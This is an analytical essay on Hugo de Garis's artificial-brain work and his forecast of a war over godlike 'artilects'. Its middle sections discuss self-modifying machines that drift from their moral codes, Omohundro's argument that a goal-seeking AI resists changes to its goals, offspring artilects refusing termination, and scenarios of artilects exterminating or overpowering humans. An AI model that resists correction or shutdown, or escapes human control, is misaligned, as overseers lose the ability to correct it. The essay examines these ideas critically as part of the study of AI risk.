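# Cosmists and Terrans: Hugo de Garis's forecast of a war over godlike machines

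## Hugo de Garis and his artificial brains

Hugo de Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, is a retired computer scientist who spent some twenty years trying to build artificial brains. He is better known for forecasting that such work will lead to a war that kills billions. He argues that machines vastly more intelligent than people will become possible in the 21st century, and that humanity will divide so bitterly over whether to build them that the two sides will go to war.

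*The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a book-length manuscript, begins its forecast with robots that clean houses and teach children. They sell so well that brain-like machines come to dominate the world economy, and each year's models are smarter than the last. Their owners begin to wonder where the improvement should stop. One or more nasty incidents then turn most of society against further research and lead to a global ban. Those who want to continue do so in secret, and late in the century the two sides fight. De Garis coined the word "gigadeath" for the number of dead.

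De Garis uses the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for a machine far more intelligent than any human, usually saying trillions of trillions of times more. A Cosmist wants artilects built and accepts the risk that they will exterminate humanity. The word comes from "cosmos" and is unrelated to the older Russian philosophy of the same name. A Terran, from the Latin for earth, wants artilects never to exist, because that is the only way to eliminate the risk. The ban Terrans want applies only above a certain level of intelligence, so it would still allow cleaning robots. The two camps disagree over what de Garis calls "species dominance", the question of whether humans or machines should be the most powerful beings on Earth.

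The Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding machinery to their own brains. In the 2001 glossary, de Garis left open whether they were a third camp or a branch of the Cosmists. *The Artilect War*, a short 2008 conference paper with the same title as the manuscript, gives them their own section, but de Garis expects Terrans to see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect. He considers himself a Cosmist but has misgivings.

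### From physics to brain building

De Garis studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics in Australia, left the country at 23, tutored Cambridge undergraduates in mathematics, and then worked in the computer industry in Brussels, which bored him. At 40 he went back to university, and he received a doctorate from the Université Libre de Bruxelles in 1991. After a fellowship in Tsukuba, Japan, he joined the ATR laboratories near Kyoto in 1993 as head of what he called the Brain Builder Group, and stayed until early 2000. He then spent about a year at Starlab, a Brussels research laboratory that went bankrupt in 2001. He worked at Utah State University until 2006, then taught at Wuhan and Xiamen universities in China, and retired in late 2010.

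De Garis's method came from his doctoral work. A neural network is a set of simulated brain cells that pass signals to one another, and each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal it carries. De Garis used 16 cells, each connected to every cell including itself, which makes 256 connections. At 8 bits per weight, a string of 2,048 zeros and ones describes the whole network. He then applied a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. It generated a hundred such strings at random, built the network that each described, and used the network to move a pair of stick legs on a screen. It copied the strings whose legs walked farthest, with a few random changes and some swapping of pieces between strings, and discarded the rest. After hundreds of rounds, the legs walked well.

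One network could produce one behaviour, so de Garis combined several to produce many in a simulated four-legged creature called Lizzy. It had separate networks for walking, turning, pecking and mating, plus others that detected signals and chose between behaviours. He called each network a module. Every added module slowed the simulation, and his Macintosh could run about a dozen at most.

In the summer of 1992 an engineer at George Mason University in Virginia told de Garis about field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose wiring a user sets by sending in a string of bits. Some types can be rewired this way any number of times. De Garis saw that a genetic algorithm could evolve the wiring string, so that circuits could evolve inside the chip at electronic speed. He called this "evolvable hardware", and by 2001 the field had its own conferences.

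### How the CAM-Brain Machine worked

De Garis built the brain from cellular automata, grids of cells in which each cell updates its state at every clock tick, based on its own state and those of its neighbours. ("CAM" stands for cellular automata machine.) He wrote rules by hand that made trails of cells grow and carry signals like nerve fibres. The two-dimensional version needed 11,000 rules. In 1996 he reported more than 160,000 for the three-dimensional version, though he later put the figure at about 60,000. Either way, there were far too many rules to wire into chips, and in 1996 Felix Gers, a young German who had joined the project, devised a much simpler model that would fit.

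In the simpler model, which De Garis and Korkin (2001) explain in *An artificial brain*, a module grows in a cube of 24 by 24 by 24 cells, roughly 14,000 in all. Its string of bits determines which cells are neurons and gives every cell six further bits, one for each face. At the first tick, each neuron starts a fibre at each of its faces. The fibre is an axon, which carries signals away, if the bit for that face is 1, and a dendrite, which brings signals in, if it is 0. At every later tick, an empty cell that touches a fibre becomes part of it if the fibre cell's bit for the shared face is 1. Growth stops after several hundred ticks, when the fibres have filled the space.

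The neurons then send each other single-bit signals. Each signal travels along an axon until the axon meets a dendrite, then along the dendrite to its neuron. There it adds one to a counter or subtracts one, depending on another evolved bit. When the counter passes a threshold, usually 2, the neuron fires and the counter returns to zero.

Michael Korkin, an electronic engineer in Colorado, built the machine that did all this in hardware, using 72 Xilinx chips. It could evolve a population of about a hundred circuits through several hundred generations in about a second. The winning circuit became a module of up to about a thousand neurons and went into ordinary computer memory, which had room for 64,000 modules. People whom de Garis called brain architects decided what each module should do and specified by hand which output fed which input. In a second mode, the machine could run the whole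 assembly at 130 billion cell updates a second, which its designers considered fast enough to control a robot in real time.

The robot was to be a life-sized kitten, called "Robokoneko" in Japanese and "Robokitty" in English, with 23 motors and a radio link to the machine. De Garis and Korkin wanted anyone watching the kitten, expert or not, to be able to see that a brain was controlling it.

### A billion neurons by 2001

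De Garis (1995) made the promise in the title of a paper, *The Evolutionary Engineering of a Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001*, and used nearly the same title again in 1996. At the time, most researchers worked with networks of tens or hundreds of neurons, and colleagues laughed at him.

De Garis set out his reasoning in a 1996 progress report, *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*. Evolving a network of four neurons on his workstation would take 4.6 days. Special-purpose machines were already thousands of times faster, and if electronics went on doubling in speed and density every two years, a hundred machines of the 2001 generation would evolve a billion neurons in about two months. This estimate covers only computing time, and he noted that it left out the human thinking. The circuits he had evolved in the new medium were small. One grew as many connections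 as possible, another held a constant output, a third oscillated at a chosen frequency after a full day's computing, and a fourth, with 16 detector neurons, measured the direction and speed of a moving line.

The plan kept changing after that. The next figures come from de Garis's 1997 seminar abstract, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, and a technical report by de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*.

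| Where the plan appears | Size of the brain | When |
|---|---|---|
| Papers of 1995 and 1996 | 1 billion neurons | 2001 |
| Seminar abstract, 1997 | 10,000 modules of about 100 neurons for the kitten, so about 1 million | modules to evolve in 1998 |
| ATR technical report | up to 32,000 modules and 40 million neurons | 1999 |
| De Garis and Korkin, 2001 | 64,000 modules and 75 million neurons | in about two years |
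| China-Brain Project, 2008 | 15,000 modules | a four-year project |

According to the 1997 abstract, the billion neurons were still on schedule and the group's circuits already contained 10 million. That was probably a count of neurons that had been grown but given no particular task. The year before, de Garis had hung up an eight-square-metre poster showing 100,000 neurons, and he reported no task for them either. By 1999, in *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis was calling the billion neurons the project's "original aim".

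The figure of 75 million is the number of neurons that the machine could hold and update if somebody evolved all the modules to fill it. In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis points out that this is only one order of magnitude short of a billion, and thinks that the people who laughed in 1993 would not have laughed if they could have seen the machine. But he had promised a brain in 1993, and a few lines later he admits, "I still do not have an artificial brain to show off to people."

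By then, four CAM-Brain Machines existed, at $400,000 to $500,000 each. The first reached Kyoto in early 1999 with faults, and de Garis said proper evolution experiments could not begin until the middle of 2000. These experiments dealt with single modules, such as one that could tell whether a line was moving up or down. Some modules did not evolve as intended, or at all, and de Garis knew of no theory that could explain why. The examples that de Garis and Korkin published came from software simulation. In one, the target was five alternating runs of zeros and ones, starting with zeros, and the best evolved circuit made every switch in the right order but one to three ticks late. In another, the circuit followed an irregular target curve fairly well for a limited time, then lost it.

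The hardware was real and fast, but nobody showed that thousands of evolved modules, once joined, would form anything like a brain. Bioprocess Online (1999) reported that the builders themselves could not predict exactly how the system would perform when they linked it to the kitten. They never found out. Xilinx had stopped making the chip, Starlab collapsed, and de Garis published his last CAM-Brain paper in 2002. The later Chinese project had a grant of 3 million yuan and aimed for less than a quarter as many modules, and de Garis retired before its four years were up.

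### The exact target

Money and chip supplies explain part of this, but Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who admired the project, also saw a limit in the design. In *Hugo de Garis*, a profile written around 2001, he observed that the machine could evolve a module only if its user specified the exact output for each input. That works for detecting a moving line, where the right answer is known in advance, but works badly for something like learning to deal with other minds, where no list of correct outputs exists. Goertzel expected the machine to need substantial changes before it could serve in a complete AI system.

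In de Garis's doctoral work, the score had been the distance walked, so the genetic algorithm was free to discover a way of walking. The CAM-Brain Machine scored a circuit by how closely its output matched a target curve, which somebody had to supply. For the kitten's movements, de Garis and Korkin planned to evolve the motions first in commercial simulation software, at software speed, and then have the machine evolve circuits that reproduced them. They admitted that this ran counter to the idea of evolvable hardware. The hard part, finding out how a kitten should move, would be done in the simulation software rather than by the machine.

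The modules also required human labour. The machine could evolve a module in a second, but de Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour for a person to decide what the module should do and how to score it. For 64,000 modules, that is 32,000 hours of work, not including time spent debugging the connections.

De Garis did not think these troubles counted against his forecast. If he failed to build a brain, he wrote, others would succeed. That reasoning is fair, since the forecast depends on what the technology of the later 21st century can do, and the troubles of one machine in Kyoto are weak evidence of that. But they do bear on his authority. He introduced himself to readers as a professional brain builder who could see the potential of coming technologies more clearly than most, and he hoped this standing would help him raise the alarm. By the time he wrote that, he had missed his own dates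 for evolving the kitten's modules (1998) and building a first artificial brain (1999), and the billion neurons he had promised for 2001 were out of reach.

### The order of the texts

The forecast also predates the brain project. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, published in the June issue of *AI Magazine*, de Garis (1989) already used the word "artilect", expected the question of the dominant species to rule 21st-century politics, and called for a world conference on it. A companion piece for philosophers, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), dates from May 1989, although the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* published it the following year. He was then a doctoral student just starting on genetic algorithms, four years before he took his post at ATR.

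By 1995 de Garis had written an essay on "Cosmism" whose title included the words "global ideological warfare", and he offered to email it to readers of his 1996 progress report. *Wired* interviewed him in August 1997, and within days Finney (1997) summarised the two camps for an internet mailing list in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. A second *Wired* interview followed that December. The debate was new to most readers, although its central question had been in print for eight years.

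The manuscript of *The Artilect War* is dated 2001 and labeled "second version". ETC Publications published the book under the same title in 2005. The 2008 conference paper condenses the argument into a few pages of numbered points and lists only the book as a reference.

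## 1989 and 1990: the dilemma is first stated

De Garis's first two papers on the artilect are short, and he wrote them for different readers. *What If AI Succeeds?* was for AI researchers, whom he called "intelligists". He expected computers to have as many artificial neurons as the human brain within one human generation, and he expected researchers to work out how to use them in brain-like ways within two. He called for a world conference and went through rival political and technological scenarios for the rise of the artilect. The six-page paper was the first article in *AI Magazine*, Vol. 10 No. 2 (1989).

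*The 21st. Century Artilect*, the companion piece for philosophers, gives the reasoning behind the alarm. De Garis asked philosophers to found a new branch of applied moral philosophy for the problem. He repeated the request in 2008, by then calling the field "artilect ethics", and remarked that most philosophers were still unaware of the issue. De Garis and Halioris (2009) were still urging people to start the debate.

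The danger was an old idea. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous machines, begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 expected machines to become the superior race and wanted people to destroy them all. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine could design a better machine, setting off an "explosion" of progress. In 1970 he proposed an association to consider the consequences, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The timeline runs to 1993 but does not include de Garis, and none of its entries contains his prediction that people would go to war with one another over whether to build such machines.

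### The "Darwinian artilect"

De Garis accepted that engineers would build machines that were plainly intelligent and remained totally obedient. Those did not worry him, and he reserved the word "artilect" for a machine smart enough to experiment on itself, trying new structures and behaviours and keeping the ones that worked better. Genes fix the architecture of a human brain, but this "Darwinian artilect" could keep adding components, and its signals would travel about a million times faster than nerve impulses. Each improvement would help it make the next, until it was as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

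His argument that nobody could trust such a machine has six steps:

1. An artilect can change any part of itself, including the parts that govern the rest.
2. Every machine is a physical object, so its control over itself has an upper limit. Somewhere it has "top level structures" that judge everything below them and that nothing above them judges.
3. When the artilect changes those structures, it therefore has no higher standard by which to tell an improvement from a mistake.
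4. Living things have the same problem, and in their case the only test is survival. The artilect may have no other test either.
5. Its concern for people is as changeable as the rest of it, and survival does not require such concern.
6. People therefore cannot rely on any moral code they give it at the start.

The paper implies the second half of step 5 through an example. During a shortage of materials on Earth, artilects whose "moral circuits" have changed decide to reduce the load on the planet by removing the hungriest of the inferior species. People would get no warning, because understanding what a change to an artilect's brain will do takes a greater intellect than theirs. De Garis also observed that people kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms.

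He was least sure of step 4, calling it only "just possible" that artilects would have no alternative to survival as a test. He saw that this is an odd test for something that need never die. Every failed experiment would be a new immortal being, which might refuse to let its parents terminate it and would keep using scarce resources. Artilects could limit their experiments and stagnate. They could also replace old versions with new ones, as living things do by reproducing and dying, or emigrate into space as their numbers grew.

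### Asimov's laws

Many people's first answer to the dilemma was to build rules into the machines, and the best-known rules came from fiction. Isaac Asimov put forward his laws of robotics in 1940 and refined them for 45 years, according to Roger Clarke's essay on whether they could control real machines. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

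Critics usually complain about the content of Asimov's laws. Mind Matters (2019) quotes the philosopher Chris Stokes, who thinks the first law fails because language is ambiguous and many ethical problems have no simple yes or no answer. De Garis had a different objection, which would apply even to perfectly worded laws. "Asimov's robots were not artilects," he wrote, and a machine that makes random changes to itself to see whether they lead to improvements may lose its laws in the process.

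By 2001 de Garis had spent more than a decade evolving circuits. A reader had suggested writing "respect for humanity" into the BIOS (the basic program that links a computer's hardware to its operating system) of the earliest artilects, so that later generations would inherit it. De Garis replied that a brain builder who uses evolution gives up hope of fully understanding the result, and so cannot predict how it will behave. A circuit that prohibited harm would also change whenever the instructions for growing it mutated. He added that a smart enough artilect could undo the programming if it chose to.

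That last point is incomplete. An artilect may well be able to delete its concern for people, but it would need a reason to, and it would still have that concern until it did.

### Could a machine keep its goals while changing itself?

The same gap appears between steps 2 and 3. An artilect has nothing above its top-level structures, but it can use those structures to judge a replacement before installing it. Suppose its highest aim is to protect people, and it is considering a redesign that would make it faster but indifferent to them. It would reject the redesign as disastrous for its present aim. Steve Omohundro later made this argument in general form in a paper on "AI drives", which *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses as one of five famous predictions. Omohundro expected a machine that pursues a goal to resist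 changes to that goal, because a version of itself with other goals would do less to achieve it.

De Garis partly concedes this when he imagines parent artilects deciding that an experiment has failed. The offspring is still alive, so the parents must be judging it by some standard other than survival.

Self-modification does not have to be random. The connectionists of the 1980s, whose work had prompted de Garis's paper, often trained their networks by backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each connection to reduce the error. De Garis's own genetic algorithms did rely on chance, and he seems to have assumed that artilects would work the same way. But his paper is inconsistent: in one passage artilects discover new principles of intelligence and use them to redesign themselves, while a little later their changes are "random and chancy". If the changes are random, it is hard to see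 why a smarter machine would be so much better at making them, and the runaway growth in intelligence becomes doubtful. A machine that understood how to improve itself could use the same understanding to protect its values.

A good reply on de Garis's behalf starts from his own remark that people cannot foresee the effects of changing a brain greater than theirs. An artilect designing a successor more intelligent than itself is in the same position. It can test a modified copy, but a copy that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. If the artilect's values are spread over billions of evolved connections, it may be no better at reading them than its builders were. Small errors could then pass every inspection and add up over thousands of redesigns. Where many artilects compete for materials, those that spend less effort on checking may multiply faster, so survival would become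 the test after all, whatever any single artilect wanted.

This argument is stronger than the one he published because it doesn't need step 3. But it depends partly on competition, and that part might not apply to one dominant artilect or a group that policed its own members. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, Bess describes proposals to build certain kinds of morality into machines irreversibly. That would prevent the drift only if the builders knew how to find a value inside a machine and recognise it in the machine's successor.

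Even a machine that preserved its goals perfectly would also preserve its builders' mistakes. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, an entry in Muehlhauser's timeline, machines follow the directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" and lobotomise people who resist, though their code never drifts. So if Omohundro is right, the danger moves from later redesigns to the first version.

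De Garis is justified if he claims only that nobody could guarantee that a moral code would survive repeated redesign, especially in machines produced by evolution. He has not shown that the code would probably fail, and for the most part he did not claim that it would. His phrase was that people "could never be sure".

It is less clear why anyone would build such a machine when obedient ones were available. De Garis defined the artilect as beyond human control, so it is disobedient partly by definition. One reader raised this objection and proposed that researchers stop just short of the artilect. In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis answered that people would feel a religious pull to create godlike creatures. His 1989 explanation had relied more on the generals.

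### Physicists, soldiers and a world state

De Garis compared the AI researchers of the late 1980s with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. He wrote that just after the news that uranium atoms could split, very few physicists thought hard about life in a nuclear age, or about a war in which billions would die. He feared that his colleagues were rushing ahead in the same way. He thought their invention could be worse, since an atomic bomb is "totally stupid" and people control it.

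Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and early in 1939 he asked fellow physicists to keep their results secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Szilard then helped to draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb, and the American bomb project grew partly out of that warning. De Garis admired Szilard's mix of technical and political talent, and complained in 2001 that too many of the physicists had qualms only after the bombs fell. Szilard's earlier qualms did not stop the bomb, so his case is better evidence for the strength of military pressure than for the value of an early debate.

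The comparison also makes AI look more advanced than it was. The physicists of 1939 had a laboratory result and could measure the energy it released. AI researchers had no comparable result in 1989, so nobody could say with much confidence how far away the danger was.

De Garis doubted that anyone could stop the work, mainly because of military pressure. He thought a worldwide ban on artilects beyond an agreed point would need a world state to enforce it, and he did not expect one in time. Without a world state, each power would argue that stopping was too dangerous in case the "other side" built smarter soldier robots, and the research might continue until it was too late. He wrote this six months before the Berlin Wall opened. By 2001 he had made the United States and China the rivals, but his argument was otherwise the same. Others had made it before him. Muehlhauser quotes a 1966 text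 by Cade, who reasoned that a nation led by a superior machine intelligence would come to dominate the world, so sooner or later somebody would try to build one.

De Garis partly retracted this in the next paragraph of the 1990 paper. He wrote that the artilect question alone was a strong reason to set up a skeleton world government within a generation, and that with better telecommunications and a common world language the idea might be less naive than it sounded. By 2008 he thought a global government was likely by mid-century, but this did not reassure him, because in his later war scenario the Terrans seize that government.

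A ban can work without a world state. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the treaty worked, but no army depended on those chemicals and industry found substitutes. The 1972 convention against biological weapons is closer to the case de Garis had in mind. The Soviet Union signed it and then went on developing the weapons in secret. A ban on something with military value needs a way to catch cheats, such as a world police force or inspections. Whether inspections would be enough depends on how easy artilect research is to hide.

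De Garis then supposed that the world had agreed on a ban or a moratorium, and asked whether it should last forever. He suggested that humanity might have a moral duty to begin the next major phase of evolution, and that refusing would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale. The paper introduces the two factions only at this point, the Cosmists and the people he then called "Terras" or "Terrestrialists". He foresaw a bitter conflict between them on a planetary and military scale, but did not estimate the number of deaths. He took neither side and, by his later account, did not choose one for about ten years, until his friends began to call him a hypocrite.

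### A planet for the Cosmists

De Garis suggested a way out of the dilemma. 21st-century space technology might make it feasible to move whole populations of Cosmist scientists and technicians to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects "and suffer the consequences". But he acknowledged that some Terran politicians would find even this too risky, because the artilects might choose to come back and would easily overcome any defences the Terrans had installed.

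The timing is also a problem, since he expected humanity to face the decision within 50 years, which is very little time to learn how to settle distant planets. The plan also fits awkwardly with his reason for the name "Cosmist", which was that advanced artilects would probably want to leave Earth, with a trillion trillion other stars to choose from. The Terrans have less to fear from artilects built at home if the artilects are likely to leave, and if they might return, distance only delays the danger. The plan began as a negotiated settlement, but in the 1997 interview that Finney summarised, the Cosmists escape from an Earth that the Terrans dominate.

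### The dates move

The 1990 paper places the decision "20 to 50 years from now", which means between 2009 and 2039, since de Garis was writing in May 1989. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) similarly expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

De Garis's dates then moved away from Vinge's. In the 2001 manuscript, he thought it would take at least 50 years "to even begin to make real achievements in making artificial brains", with slow progress after that. He put the war in the second half of the century and expected to die before it came. The abstract of the 2008 paper places the war "late in the 21st century".

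De Garis's 1989 dates were for the decision whether to allow artilects, while his later ones were mostly for the war over it. He also pushed back the decision itself. In 2001 he expected robots to spend the next 30 to 40 years becoming useful, and he thought it premature to stop the research before artificial brains threatened to become a lot smarter. That suggests a choice in the 2030s or later, whereas the first version had allowed for one as early as 2009.

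De Garis said he was cautious because the brain has a quadrillion connections and nobody knew how it stores a memory or forms a thought. But the slower timetable also supported his forecast of war. A reader had pointed out that if artilects developed quickly, they would arrive before Cosmists and Terrans had time to form camps, let alone armies. De Garis called this a fundamental criticism and agreed that with only a few years' warning there would be no artilect war, except perhaps one between artilects and humans. He answered that brain building is so difficult that artilects would take decades to develop. After 2001, his forecast of war therefore depended on slow progress, which the original dilemma had not.

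De Garis had expected that by 2039 people would face the choice of whether to build godlike machines, and the question arose before then. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argued for closing the gates to superintelligence and to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people across most kinds of mental work).

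## The 1990s: why he expected machines trillions of times beyond us

In his first papers, de Garis wrote that artilects might be as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Over the following decade, he replaced this comparison with a calculated gap of a trillion trillion times or more. In the 2001 manuscript, he urged readers to study the numbers because he saw them as "the writing on the wall".

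### Counting bits

De Garis gave the shortest version in the 2008 paper. A human brain has about 100 billion (10¹¹) neurons. Each connects to about 10,000 others, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second. Multiplying these numbers gives at most about 10¹⁶ bits a second for the whole brain.

He compared the brain with a machine about the size of an apple, which contains roughly 10²⁴ atoms. He assumed that each atom would store one bit and could switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second. That allows 10¹⁵ switches a second for each atom and 10³⁹ for the whole object, which he rounded up to 10⁴⁰. Dividing by the brain's 10¹⁶ gives 10²⁴, his figure of a trillion trillion. Without the rounding, it would be 10²³.

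He then scaled the machine up to the size of an asteroid, and his figures for this vary. The 2008 paper gives no number of atoms, so the 10³⁷ below is his total divided by 10¹⁵.

| Machine | Parts that switch | Switches per second, each | Bits per second | Ratio to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Hand-held artilect | 10²⁴ atoms | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁹, rounded to 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ |
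| Asteroid, 2008 paper | 10³⁷ atoms | 10¹⁵ | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |
| Asteroid, 2001 manuscript | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ atoms | 10¹⁵ | 10⁵⁵ to 10⁶⁵ | 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁹ |

Some of these figures are careless. De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, put the number of atoms in an asteroid at 10³⁶ and arrived at 10⁵⁵ bit flips a second, though his own method gives 10⁵¹. The manuscript's upper figure of 10⁵⁰ atoms is about the number in the Earth, and roughly a thousand times the number in all the asteroids combined. But these errors hardly affect the argument. He estimated a gap of a factor of 10²⁴, so even if he was wrong about the brain by a factor of a million, the machine would still be a billion billion times faster.

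He also translated the speeds into human terms. An artilect with human-level ability that thought a million times faster than a person would finish a four-year PhD in 30 seconds, provided the subject required no experiments, since cells and chemicals would react no faster. An asteroid of 10⁴⁰ atoms would process as many bits in one second as 10³⁰ people do in 80-year lives.

### One bit per atom

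De Garis's reasoning started with Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year or two. De Garis extended the trend and expected each component to be a single atom by about 2020. An excited atom would represent 1 and an unexcited one 0.

Moore's law, however, concerns components on a flat surface, and de Garis wanted a solid block. A cube of 10²⁴ atoms has 100 million layers of 10¹⁶ atoms each. The CAM-Brain Machine had about a gigabyte of memory, close to 10¹⁰ bits. Even at the fastest rate he quoted, a doubling every year, twenty doublings from 2001 would multiply that by a million, which at one bit per atom would fill about one layer by 2020. The remaining factor of 100 million would have to come from stacking layers, and he had no trend to extrapolate for that.

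Researchers did store a bit on a single atom before his date. IBM (2017) announced that its scientists had written and read a bit on one magnetic holmium atom, and that two such atoms worked independently when only a nanometre apart. A current from a fine needle flipped an atom's magnetic poles, which then stayed as they were, so the scientists could read them later as a 1 or a 0 (Fortune, 2017). Scientific American's *Magnetic Hard Drives Go Atomic* describes the whole device as two magnets holding two bits.

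Ordinary disks of the time used about 100,000 atoms per bit according to Fortune, or about a million according to Scientific American. Yet IBM expected the new method to make storage only about 1,000 times denser, partly because the atoms have to be spaced apart on a surface. The needle is also a problem. If every atom in an object stores a bit, none are left for the wiring to reach them.

Commercial products are much further from the target. The hard-disk maker Seagate launched a new recording method in January 2024 and gives 3 terabytes per disk as the limit of the previous one. Seagate (2026) announced in March 2026 that drives of up to 44 terabytes were in production for two large cloud companies, and it hopes to go from about 4 terabytes per disk to 10. A 44-terabyte drive fits in the hand and holds 3.5 × 10¹⁴ bits, about three billion times fewer than de Garis expected by 2020.

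Closing that gap would take 31 more doublings. At one every two years, the gap would close in the late 2080s, which is far too late for his date but early enough for a war at the end of the century. Nobody knows whether the trend can last that long.

### Why the block would overheat

De Garis knew that a solid mass of atomic circuits, working as today's computers do, would explode from the heat. Rolf Landauer had found in the 1960s that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. An AND gate, for example, is a basic circuit with two inputs that outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Three different pairs of inputs give an output of 0, so when the gate outputs 0, it loses the information about which pair it received and gives off heat.

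At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each erased bit. A hand-held machine that erased 10³⁹ bits a second would therefore give off 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, about 17 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Reversible computing avoids erasing information. A Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs. The first input passes through unchanged, and if it is a 1, the other two swap. A second Fredkin gate swaps them back, so no information is lost. De Garis described a computer made entirely of these gates, which works out an answer, copies it, and then runs backwards to its starting state. This takes twice as long, but he believed it would produce no heat except a little when copying the answer. Engineers could then build circuits as solid blocks of any size, up to that of an asteroid. He ranked the idea among the greatest scientific discoveries of the twentieth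 century.

The theory is sound, but the heat falls to zero only if the computer runs infinitely slowly. Real switches have electrical resistance or some other kind of friction. In a well-designed reversible circuit, a step that takes twice as long wastes roughly half as much energy. De Garis wanted heatless switching and femtosecond switching in the same machine, but faster switching produces more heat. Heat also jolts atoms at random and causes errors, and correcting those errors means erasing them, which releases at least Landauer's minimum heat.

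Even if engineers cut the loss to a millionth of Landauer's minimum, the handheld object would still give off about 3 trillion watts, close to the average output of all the world's power stations. An asteroid-sized machine would be even harder to cool, because a block produces heat throughout its volume but sheds it only through its surface. Doubling its width doubles the heat that must leave through each square metre. Reversible circuits may well make future computers far more efficient, but a machine would still vaporise if every atom switched at close to the fastest conceivable rate, as de Garis's total requires.

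### Growing the machine

No chip factory could make such a block, so de Garis turned to nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules. He expected molecular robots, or "nanots", between 2020 and 2030. A nanot would read instructions from a molecular version of paper tape and put atoms in place one by one. A single nanot placing a billion atoms a second would need 30 million years to place 10²⁴ atoms, so it would first have to copy itself, with 20 doublings turning one nanot into a million.

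He doubted that anyone could coordinate them all, which would take something like a molecular city with conveyor belts. He preferred to imitate an embryo, in which a fertilised cell divides repeatedly and chemical signals switch genes on and off until the cells become different tissues. "Artificial embryology" would use an artificial equivalent of DNA to grow machines in the same way.

Nobody could predict what a string of instructions would grow into, so he proposed to evolve the strings, as he had evolved modules for the CAM-Brain Machine. Each string would grow into a blob, and nanots would score the blob by how closely it resembled the desired part. Finished parts would have matching shapes and lock together when they bumped into one another, as the parts of a virus do.

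By late 2026 nobody had built a self-copying assembler or grown a computer from artificial DNA. That does not refute him, since his forecast runs to the end of the century. But he could base his forecast for memory on an existing trend, while for these technologies he had only the example of living things, which grow brains rather than computers.

### What a quantum computer can do at once

Components as small as atoms obey quantum mechanics. De Garis concluded that artilects would be quantum computers, and that his estimates were therefore much too low.

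An ordinary register of N bits holds one of 2ᴺ possible strings. With three bits there are eight, from 000 to 111. A register of N quantum bits, or qubits, can be in a superposition, a combination of all these strings. De Garis took this to mean that the machine computes 2ᴺ things at once. For an asteroid with 10⁴⁰ atoms, N would be 10⁴⁰, and 2ᴺ would have more digits than anyone could write down. He admitted in 2001 that the best quantum computers had about seven qubits.

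A full description of N qubits takes 2ᴺ numbers, but reading them gives a single string of N bits, chosen at random, and the rest of the superposition disappears. If a quantum computer tried every combination of a lock at once, reading the result would give one combination and whether it opens the lock, which is no better than guessing.

To get a useful answer, a programmer must make the wrong answers cancel one another, like waves that meet out of step, before reading the register. This works very well for some problems. In 1994 Peter Shor found a way to do it for factoring large numbers, using a repeating pattern in the problem. For a search with no pattern to use, the best quantum method needs about the square root of the usual number of tries, such as a million instead of a million million. That is a large speedup, but tiny compared with 2ᴺ, and for many everyday calculations a quantum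 computer has no known advantage.

### Speed and intelligence

Even if all this hardware worked, it would provide only speed, and de Garis tended to treat speed as if it produced knowledge at a fixed rate. He reckoned that 10 billion people take ten years, and 10³⁵ bit flips, to double what humanity knows. An asteroid making 10⁵⁵ flips a second would therefore do the equivalent of 10²⁰ such decades of human thought every second. By the same reasoning, a supercomputer as fast as one brain should learn about as much as one person. He knew that it did not, and wrote in 2008 that the top supercomputers ran at close to 10¹⁶ bits a second but were still far from intelligent by human standards.

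Chess illustrates how little raw speed can help. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking one move further ahead means examining about 35 times as many positions. If a program that examined every position became 10²⁴ times faster, it could look about sixteen moves further ahead, eight for each player. Speed helps more in other tasks, but nobody has a scale of intelligence on which "a trillion trillion times" has a definite meaning.

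In his February 2001 essay, de Garis conceded that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence", and called them prerequisites. When colleagues pressed the point, he answered that brains already show that matter can be intelligent. When a pregnant woman eats, some of the molecules in her food become part of a baby who will be intelligent and conscious. He argued that molecules can therefore be intelligent if something arranges them properly, and that science can copy nature's arrangement as closely as it needs to. He was willing to suppose that the physicist Roger Penrose was right, and that a conscious mind takes more than computation. Whatever the extra ingredient was, nature had found a way to build it, and he thought science would too.

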